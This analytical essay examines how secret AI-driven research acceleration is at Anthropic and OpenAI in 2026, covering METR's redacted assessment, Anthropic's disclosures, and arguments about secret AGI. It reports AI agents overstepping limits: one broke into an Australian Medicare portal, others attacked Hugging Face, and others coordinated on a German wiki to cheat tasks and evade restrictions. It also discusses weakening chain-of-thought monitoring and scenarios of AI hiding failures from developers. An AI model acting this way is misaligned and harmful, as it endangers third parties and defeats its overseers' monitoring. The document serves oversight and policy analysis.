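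On October 26, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale, which warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on November 2, it admitted that this had already occurred and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported that the company based this forecast on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, and had not yet judged any current model to be over the threshold. Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

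According to Zinner, a second amendment eight days later, on November 10, stated that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the safety document would have gotten a very different impression. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

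Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration, and a company cannot keep an acceleration secret, in Scheppele's sense, before noticing it. Much of the evidence arrives late because a benchmark measures a finished model, months after the research that produced it, which is a good reason for the policy to count expectations as well as observations. In August Anthropic still put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

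However, a threshold that a company can meet by expectation is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to see its forecasts. They also have to consider the company's motives for disclosing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. News that AI is speeding up research is a selling point to investors in such a company, as well as a risk. This is a reason to want the evidence behind the statement, though it does not make the statement false. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

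## What did an outside audit of Anthropic reveal, and what stayed secret?

A small group of outsiders had seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model before the company announced that it had met its threshold. Staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined the company's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. They could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. The assessment gives an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, and it shows how much an evaluator can tell the public about evidence it may not describe.

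### What METR was able to examine

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment, says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

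METR called this access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list also includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, so it depended on Anthropic to provide the right records and to let it publish them.

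Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. These dates were among the most useful records because they let METR place models the company had never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### A doubling with wide margins

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. This estimate measures AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and covers only well-specified tasks, which people can describe exactly and grade.

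The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests. As Brinsa explains, the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. To compare gains on easy tasks with gains on hard ones, an index like this also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well.

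Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum, so further improvement hardly shows.

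Including the unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the same rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible. They also raise the estimate to a factor of 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic safety document. The assessment thus gave outsiders evidence that they could not have gotten from watching product launches.

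### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would be responsible for nearly ten of the twelve extra months. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

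Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

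In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the 80 percent is too high. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that computing power also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. If AI triples research labour and experiment compute stays the same, software improves about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples the compute, software improves three times as fast, and the labour alone would have produced only about two-fifths of that gain. With an adjustment of this kind, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

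METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since one could credit AI with the extra experiments if a company paid for them because AI had made its researchers faster. METR may have a good answer to Tadepalli, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, so readers have no way to resolve the disagreement.

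METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, while METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Under the approach to transparency METR had published on October 14, it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR disclosed both in a statement at the top of the assessment.

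This is second-order disclosure, a statement that someone is withholding information, what kind it is, and why. Here the evaluator made the statement instead of the company, which matters because a company might leave an embarrassing omission off its own list. METR makes a similar statement even when a company removes nothing important. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that apart from omissions noted in the text, none of the companies' redactions were important to the conclusions. Regular readers would therefore notice if a future METR report omitted such a statement.

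The terms had been worse for the public shortly before. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's staff had agreed to the review under older terms and expected different ones in future.

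Anthropic thus removed nothing from the review it had the power to block, but removed most of the key evidence from the one where it could remove only non-public information. The difference probably has more to do with the material each review used than with any change of attitude. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the company's risk report alone, while the November assessment used data on how Anthropic trains its models, which is exactly what a competitor would want. An evaluator with deeper access will tend to find more that it cannot publish.

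METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that other developers could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, gave a similar defence on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that outsiders would find them harder to verify without the missing details. But he said the details had commercial value and that competitors might learn from them how to speed up.

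Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and someone who fears a race between developers should take it seriously. If Anthropic published a method that doubled its pace, others could copy it. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. METR could compare what Anthropic removed with the reason it gave, and it reported that reason without endorsing it.

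### Reading the list of missing evidence

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It states that the table and the descriptions in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is a stronger assurance than a general notice that some information is missing, because a reader who trusts METR can rule out important omissions that the report does not mention.

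How much an outsider learns from an entry depends on how specific METR could be. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more Anthropic gets from the same computing power thanks to better methods. An outsider learns that Anthropic has such estimates and that METR considered them important. The outsider can also guess that the estimates are not very low, since low ones would be hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that overall progress had doubled. This guess is weak because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

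The details about bottlenecks are also missing, although the conclusion is public. Readers who expect a shortage of chips or human reviewers to slow research can't tell whether METR considered that possibility or why it was not convinced. Pozen described this problem with deep secrets, where the people who could correct a mistake never see the reasoning that contains it. For example, an engineer at another company might know of a bottleneck that METR and Anthropic both overlooked.

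Outsiders know that Anthropic has forecast how a future model will perform and that METR has seen the forecasts. They do not know whether the forecasts imply a slightly better model or one that could replace a researcher, but they know whom to ask and what to ask for.

The table also lists "key intermediate measures", but an outsider learns very little from the phrase. It might refer to quantities somewhere between researchers' work and the finished model's scores, but it could cover many things. METR explains that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information itself. Thompson's supporters face the same difficulty with public rules about secrecy, because more precise rules give more help to an adversary. An outsider can tell that something important is missing, but is hardly better placed to ask about it than if the entry were not there.

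The table covers only evidence that METR saw, so it leaves out evidence that nobody outside Anthropic has examined. METR separately disclosed one such gap. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows that someone tried to answer this question, and that it remains open, only because METR disclosed the attempt.

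### One risk report in two versions

METR's other November 5 review covered a report Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

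METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

The public sentence was accurate by Anthropic's own central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to err on the low side because it thought that estimate was probably too high. But the sentence would have been just as accurate if the factor had been 1.3. The difference matters because the company itself treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign. A legislator who read "not yet" might have put the subject off until next year, but would have had a reason to call Anthropic's executives to a hearing if told that the company might already have passed that mark.

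Readers of the public version could tell that something was missing, because the published file was called "Redacted Risk Report August 2026". But they could not tell from the words "not yet by a factor of 2" that Anthropic had expressed more doubt elsewhere. Readers can see where a line has been blacked out, but not where a short, confident sentence has replaced a longer, less certain one. Whether this was a shallow secret depends on how it is described. Everyone could know that Anthropic had withheld details of its risk assessment, but hardly anyone outside the company had reason to suspect that it thought a doubling plausible.

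Publishing some of the details would have helped competitors, but it is hard to see how publishing this doubt could have. "Close to two, and possibly above it" contains nothing about how to train a model. Competitors would have learned slightly more from it about what is possible than they did from "less than two", but much less than they did from the article in which Anthropic published its own code counts and staff survey.

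Readers had only the public wording for more than two months. METR found in its review that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by mid-July, but also agreed that the company's models at that time posed little risk of catastrophe. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high. Waiting to tell outsiders that the company may have reached it therefore shortens the warning they get.

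### Relying on METR's judgment

Because of the redactions, METR wrote, the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR gave readers some reason to trust that judgment by disclosing the disagreement within its team and listing ways it could be wrong. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions. That gives it a motive to be gentle, although its complaint about the redactions was fairly blunt.

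METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Unlike METR, readers of the November assessment have no other evidence to use.

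Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She thought it was too early to talk of auditing and verifying, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. The speedup factor is a partial exception, since Anthropic's policy specifies a number. But the range from 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that an auditor still has many choices to make, and readers can judge those choices only if they see the evidence.

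Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. On November 6, she concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Her reading was reasonable but depended on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI gave it much help, while METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, in which case the factor would be lower against the policy's baseline. But AI was already writing some of the company's code by 2025, and if that had sped up research, METR's baseline would be too fast and the true factor higher. Anthropic announced the same conclusion as Cotra four days later, although it relied on expectations of future models.

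Cotra also noticed that her estimate of a tenfold increase in research labour was close to the 12-fold speedup in the staff polls. The polls asked people how fast they felt, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Mowshowitz was less surprised by the findings than by other people's surprise. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They study this question for a living and knew that companies used AI in their research, but they still guessed too low. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it could have made a stronger case than the one it published. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not have allowed the assessment otherwise.

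He endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so legislators could read the full report and learn what else the company knows. Congress would have to specify what it wanted, and METR's table would help. A committee could ask for the forecasts and the estimates of algorithmic progress by name, but it would have to ask for the "key intermediate measures" without knowing what they measure.

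## Is today's AI acceleration a deep secret?

Anyone who follows the industry knows that AI speeds up AI research, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic knows what the "key intermediate measures" in METR's table are. Because of the problem of specification, a single verdict on the acceleration would mostly depend on how one described it. It is more useful to judge separately how secret each part is: whether AI speeds up research at all, by how much, by what methods, what the unreleased models can do, and what particular events and decisions there have been inside the companies.

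The table applies Pozen's four measures to Anthropic and OpenAI as of early December 2026. Most of the detailed figures come from these two developers. Pozen doesn't say how to weight the measures, so the last column is a judgment.

| What outsiders might not know | How many know there is something to ask about | What sorts of people | How much they know | When they learn it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
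| That AI speeds up research | Anyone who follows AI news | All sorts | A good deal | While it is happening | No longer a secret |
| By how much | Many | Evaluators, investors, journalists | A wide range, with little of the evidence | Weeks or months late | Shallow |
| By what methods | Many | Mostly staff, a few evaluators | Outlines | Late or never | Shallow, with deep details |
| What unreleased models can do | Many | Staff, sometimes evaluators | Selected results | Usually when the company chooses | Shallow, but a sudden jump could be deep |
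| Particular events and decisions | Sometimes no outsider | Staff, later officials or journalists | Often nothing at first | Sometimes months late | Often deep at first |

### What outsiders know enough to ask

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic hides that AI speeds up its research. OpenAI has said that several of its teams no longer hold office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle most of those problems, according to Kahn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the acceleration as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down, Brinsa reports.

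The size of the acceleration is still partly secret, but outsiders know enough to ask about it. METR raised the possibility of a large speedup in its May review. Mowshowitz points out that in late September, the safety document for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. A careful reader could therefore have followed Anthropic's estimates through the autumn, but would not have learned of the doubt the company left out of its public report in August. Anthropic's figures also show outsiders what to ask OpenAI for, since OpenAI has published no speedup factor for its research as a whole.

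Outsiders know that both companies keep their methods to themselves. For most purposes they do not need the details, but they have reason to ask about methods that make the research harder to supervise. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that this check was becoming less reliable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, adds that OpenAI's tests of its new model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Because OpenAI disclosed these problems, a legislator has much more reason to ask whether the agents doing AI research leave a record that people can check. She can ask this without requesting anything a competitor could copy.

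People also know that the companies have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Five days later, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported, the company revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is strong evidence of the model's ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of its ability in hacking or AI research. It doesn't show how long staff had been using the model. A company also has more reason to announce a famous proof than a dangerous ability.

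Evaluators sometimes see more. For its pilot study, METR had access to the most capable internal models of all four companies, including their raw chains of thought. But the study covered four weeks in February and March, so it excluded models the companies finished later. People expect a developer to have a next model, so its existence is a shallow secret at most. How much better it is than the last one can remain a deep secret until an outsider tests it or the company announces a result.

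### Two incidents that stayed unknown for months

Asking about an event is harder, because an outsider usually needs some hint that it happened. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give an idea of how long such a secret can last. Both came out of training and testing new models, the work that AI is speeding up, though neither is a measurement of acceleration.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one of them from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. On June 18 (early June 19 in Australia), an in-house OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.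 OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company began this review because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff found the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The public found out around September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had revealed the breach.

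The secrecy changed over these fourteen weeks. For nearly eight of them, OpenAI does not seem to have noticed the breach, so it was not yet keeping a secret. For the next four, its staff knew and Australians had no reason to suspect anything, so the breach was a deep secret. For the last two, a growing number of Australian officials knew but the public did not, so the secret was shallower and the government was also keeping it. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

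OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That criticism seems fair, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation. Bot Mutiny also cites a *Guardian* report that Sam Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September and, according to Marles, did not mention the breach.

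The other incident took place on a website that anyone could read. On September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, many of them to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

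Volunteers who ran the site had noticed the strange pages by June and were deleting them. But The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) notes that nobody outside OpenAI identified what was happening until late August, when the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The company confirmed it only after the story appeared. Nolan reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

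How deep the secret was depends on which fact counts as the secret. The volunteers knew by June that machines were filling an obscure wiki with text. But the fact that a leading developer's agents were helping each other cheat was a deep secret until late August, even though much of the evidence was on public pages.

### Developers that publish little

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough for people to argue about their figures. Few other large developers are completely silent on the subject. For example, Alphabet has said that AI generates half of the new code at its subsidiary Google, and both Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot study. But a company could disclose all this without revealing whether it now develops new models twice as fast as it used to.

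Most people who follow AI would assume that a company that doesn't disclose its AI acceleration uses its models much as its rivals do. The mere fact of acceleration is therefore close to an open secret, and the company's silence does little to hide it.

This is not quite like Pozen's Soviet example, however, in which people knew what their own government did. Outsiders know much less about a silent developer, because they mostly infer what it does from what other companies have said. That inference is good enough to establish that AI helps with the research, but it is poor evidence of how much. Two companies with equally good models may differ in how much computing power they can spare for experiments, or in how much work their researchers hand over to agents. METR got a lower speedup factor when it included other developers' models, which is some reason not to assume that everyone is moving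 at Anthropic's pace.

A company may also be silent because it has not measured its acceleration. It then has no number to conceal, though it may have records from which someone could calculate one. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has no measurement or is refusing to publish one.

So a silent developer's speedup factor is usually a shallow secret, because its rivals have made the question familiar and anyone can ask the company. The secret would be deeper if the company were moving much faster than its rivals, because people who assumed it was about average would be wrong and would have no particular reason to check.

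### Do general warnings make all of this shallow?

People inside the companies have repeatedly warned the public. Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, so readers could tell that there might be incidents it had not reported.

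On this view, everything still hidden is a detail of something the public already knows. Mowshowitz comes close to saying this. He argues that people with access to the secret information had been saying as loudly as they could that it was alarming, so nobody should have been surprised when some of it came out and was alarming. He adds that outsiders could have reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from Anthropic's published data on automation. The writer Benjamin Todd did this and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

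The discovery of the wiki is good evidence for this view, because it began with a general warning. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. According to the researchers' account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they then asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent might be able to write to using GET requests, which browsers normally use just to fetch a page. Its answers included early wikis, so they searched those and found the agents' pages about five weeks after the announcement. Volunteers then joined the search and had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by September 10, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this was unconfirmed, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a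 particular company.

The case against this view is that people can learn of a specific change from a warning only if they would have been less likely to hear the warning without that change. AI companies have called their technology dangerous for years. Someone who heard this when AI was making research slightly faster, and again when research was going twice as fast, could not have told from the warnings that anything had changed. Even the experts whose surprise puzzled Mowshowitz had heard all the warnings.

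The Medicare breach is an even clearer example. Services Australia learned of it only because OpenAI told it. After July 21, every organisation with a website had some reason to wonder whether an OpenAI agent had broken in, but because that reason applied equally to all of them, it gave each one only weak grounds to suspect a breach of its own systems.

Sometimes a warning was specific enough to prompt the right question, but asking it did not help either. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, and the congressmen learned about the wiki from the press. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Commission, which can require reports of serious incidents, had received one about the wiki but would not say when.

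Pozen counts timing towards depth, and it helps to judge between the two views. People often learned of the events too late to influence the decisions that depended on them. OpenAI knew for four weeks about a weakness in a government server that the agency could have started fixing at once had it known. The story about the wiki came out the day after OpenAI released Astra, too late for anyone to use it to argue that the company should explain what its agents had been doing before releasing a model that was harder to monitor. Other decisions were still open. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and can now cite the breach in support of it.

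The general warnings worked better for the acceleration itself. Legislators know about it while they can still regulate it, and they know which company has the most detailed records. But they learned how large it was later than they might have. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold by mid-July, but published that view on November 5, two days after Americans elected a new House of Representatives. Ryan had promised House hearings if the Democrats won a majority. Voters had the companies' own figures and Anthropic's statement, made the day before the election, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no outside estimate that its progress had roughly doubled.

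The delay between mid-July and November 5 was about 16 weeks. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in 32 weeks.

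## Could a much larger acceleration be hidden completely?

The acceleration that outsiders learned about in 2026 was roughly a doubling. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had warned of something much larger. He argued in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) months before the public found out. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance somebody would build one before 2030.

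### Kokotajlo's premises and the events of 2026

His argument starts from the delay between a company first having a new capability and announcing it, which he guessed was typically three to nine months. In an earlier example, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

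The guess has held up fairly well. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold by mid-July 2026. Just under four months later, in a filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had done so. But companies announce some things much sooner than others. OpenAI announced its mathematical proof while the model that found it was still unreleased. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also notes several models that went only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Most people could read about these models but not use them, so a longer wait for access does not always mean deeper secrecy.

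Kokotajlo expected company leaders to try to lengthen the delay while they used the new system to build better ones. They would fear that the public would react badly and that competitors would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also worry that someone would slow them down or shut them down.

Fear of competitors is a real reason for secrecy, but mainly for hiding methods. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole access to a system that speeds up research has strong reasons to guard it, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both publicised the acceleration itself, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, which a company hiding from regulators would be unlikely to do. This counts against Kokotajlo's premise for now. It is weaker evidence about a company that believes it is a few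 months from AGI, because such a company would have far more to lose if a government stopped it.

He also expected very few people to know. A few teams, the leadership and the security staff would understand what the newest systems could do, and a few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read the reports and make the decisions. Kokotajlo thinks that even a company with bad intentions would tell the president, because a president who already knew would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Otherwise, a whistleblower could alarm the White House into shutting the project down.

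This premise fits 2026 least well. Anthropic still gave most of its employees access to its new models, and it let METR's evaluators question staff and study its records. But Kokotajlo was describing a later stage, and companies may restrict access more as their models improve.

From these premises he predicts two harms. The first is that the insiders will wrongly believe their AI systems have the goals they intended. He argues that once AI systems are more capable than their developers and have wide access to the company's computers, a single failure that a system tries to hide from its developers could be catastrophic. A few dozen hurried people are likely to miss such a failure. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

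The Medicare breach gives this some support, since OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done. But the delay was a lapse in monitoring, and there is no sign that the agent deliberately hid anything.

The other harm could happen even if the AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted. The small group in charge of them would have unprecedented power and might use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary route, in which the leaders might worry that if they gave up power they would be tried for earlier reckless decisions, and might ask their AI systems how to avoid that. The events of 2026 do not test this prediction, because no developer has yet had such a system.

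Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought news of each milestone would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out regardless of what the American public is told. He therefore favours public reporting requirements, though he says he is not confident in any of this.

### When AI does the work, fewer people know

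*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a similar danger. The most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, and in 2025 there appeared to be no rules governing this in-house use. The report considers a case where AI systems speed up the building of their successors until progress runs away, without any "externally visible warning shots". A model used only in-house doesn't have the millions of customers whose experiments and complaints provide some warning about a public model, whether or not its developer wants that.

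Automation also changes who keeps the secret. A company that wanted to do much more research used to have to hire many more researchers, so more people knew about the project. Now it can run more agents instead. In Pozen's terms, this makes the secret deeper by number, because fewer people need to know it. It probably also makes the secret deeper by variety, because the people who remain will tend to be executives and senior researchers with similar training and financial interests in the company. A small group of insiders in government can still include a judge or a senator, but a company that automates its research ends up with fewer and less varied insiders unless it deliberately brings in outsiders.

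The number of people who know a secret can greatly affect how long it lasts. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the secret each month, whatever the others do. If 1,000 people know, the chance that the secret lasts six months is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25 percent. If 30 people know, it is about 84 percent. These figures are invented, and real insiders influence one another. Pozen also suspects that very deep secrets are more likely to leak. But to offset the smaller number, each of the 30 would have to be about 33 times as likely to talk.

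AI agents do not change jobs or confide in friends, and a company can monitor them far more closely than it could monitor employees. The company also decides how they should behave if they find wrongdoing. Kokotajlo's list of questions that a handful of insiders would settle includes whether an AI system should alert the public or the government if it finds that its developers have become corrupt.

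But agents have already leaked secrets by accident, as OpenAI's did on the German wiki. An automated workforce may be more likely than a human one to leak a secret accidentally, even if it is less likely to do so deliberately.

### What could give the secret away

Even a heavily automated company would have some human staff, and some of them would leave. Jacob Coxon publicly criticised Anthropic when he left in 2026, and others take what they know to a competitor. Former staff would struggle to convince the public, because AI companies have promoted their products so heavily that a researcher who says AI has transformed her work may sound like an advertisement. She would probably need internal records to persuade anyone, and Kokotajlo expects that a White House that knew the secret would help discredit her.

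Investors are a stronger force, at least for companies that need their money. Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale documents that it had met its threshold. A developer could say less if it had government funding or large profits from another business, or if it kept selling weaker models to pay for research on a better one.

Computing power is hard to hide because large data centres are visible from the air. But the same data centre can serve customers one week and run research agents the next, and a company would have built most of its data centres before any sudden acceleration began. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a developer has, but they can't see how the developer is using it.

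Competition limits how long a company can stay ahead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This doesn't rule out a large hidden lead, because the comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. If a developer's best in-house model is six months ahead of anything on sale, it is about ten months ahead of the open-weight models. A rival that catches up also has no duty to tell the public what it has learned.

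In *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (2014), the legal scholar Mark Fenster doubts that even governments can keep secrets reliably. He points out that the United States spent more than $11 billion on its classification system in 2011 and still lost secrets all the time. Officials leak information on purpose or by mistake, and some of it is available from sources the government does not control. People who notice the secrecy also learn that there is something to look for.

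A history of the CIA-organised 1954 coup in Guatemala illustrates this last point. The agency removed names and parts of the operation before releasing the text, and the published edition kept the blank spaces. Readers told its author, Nick Cullather, that they checked whether their guesses fitted the gaps. Readers of METR's redacted assessment can test their guesses in a similar way.

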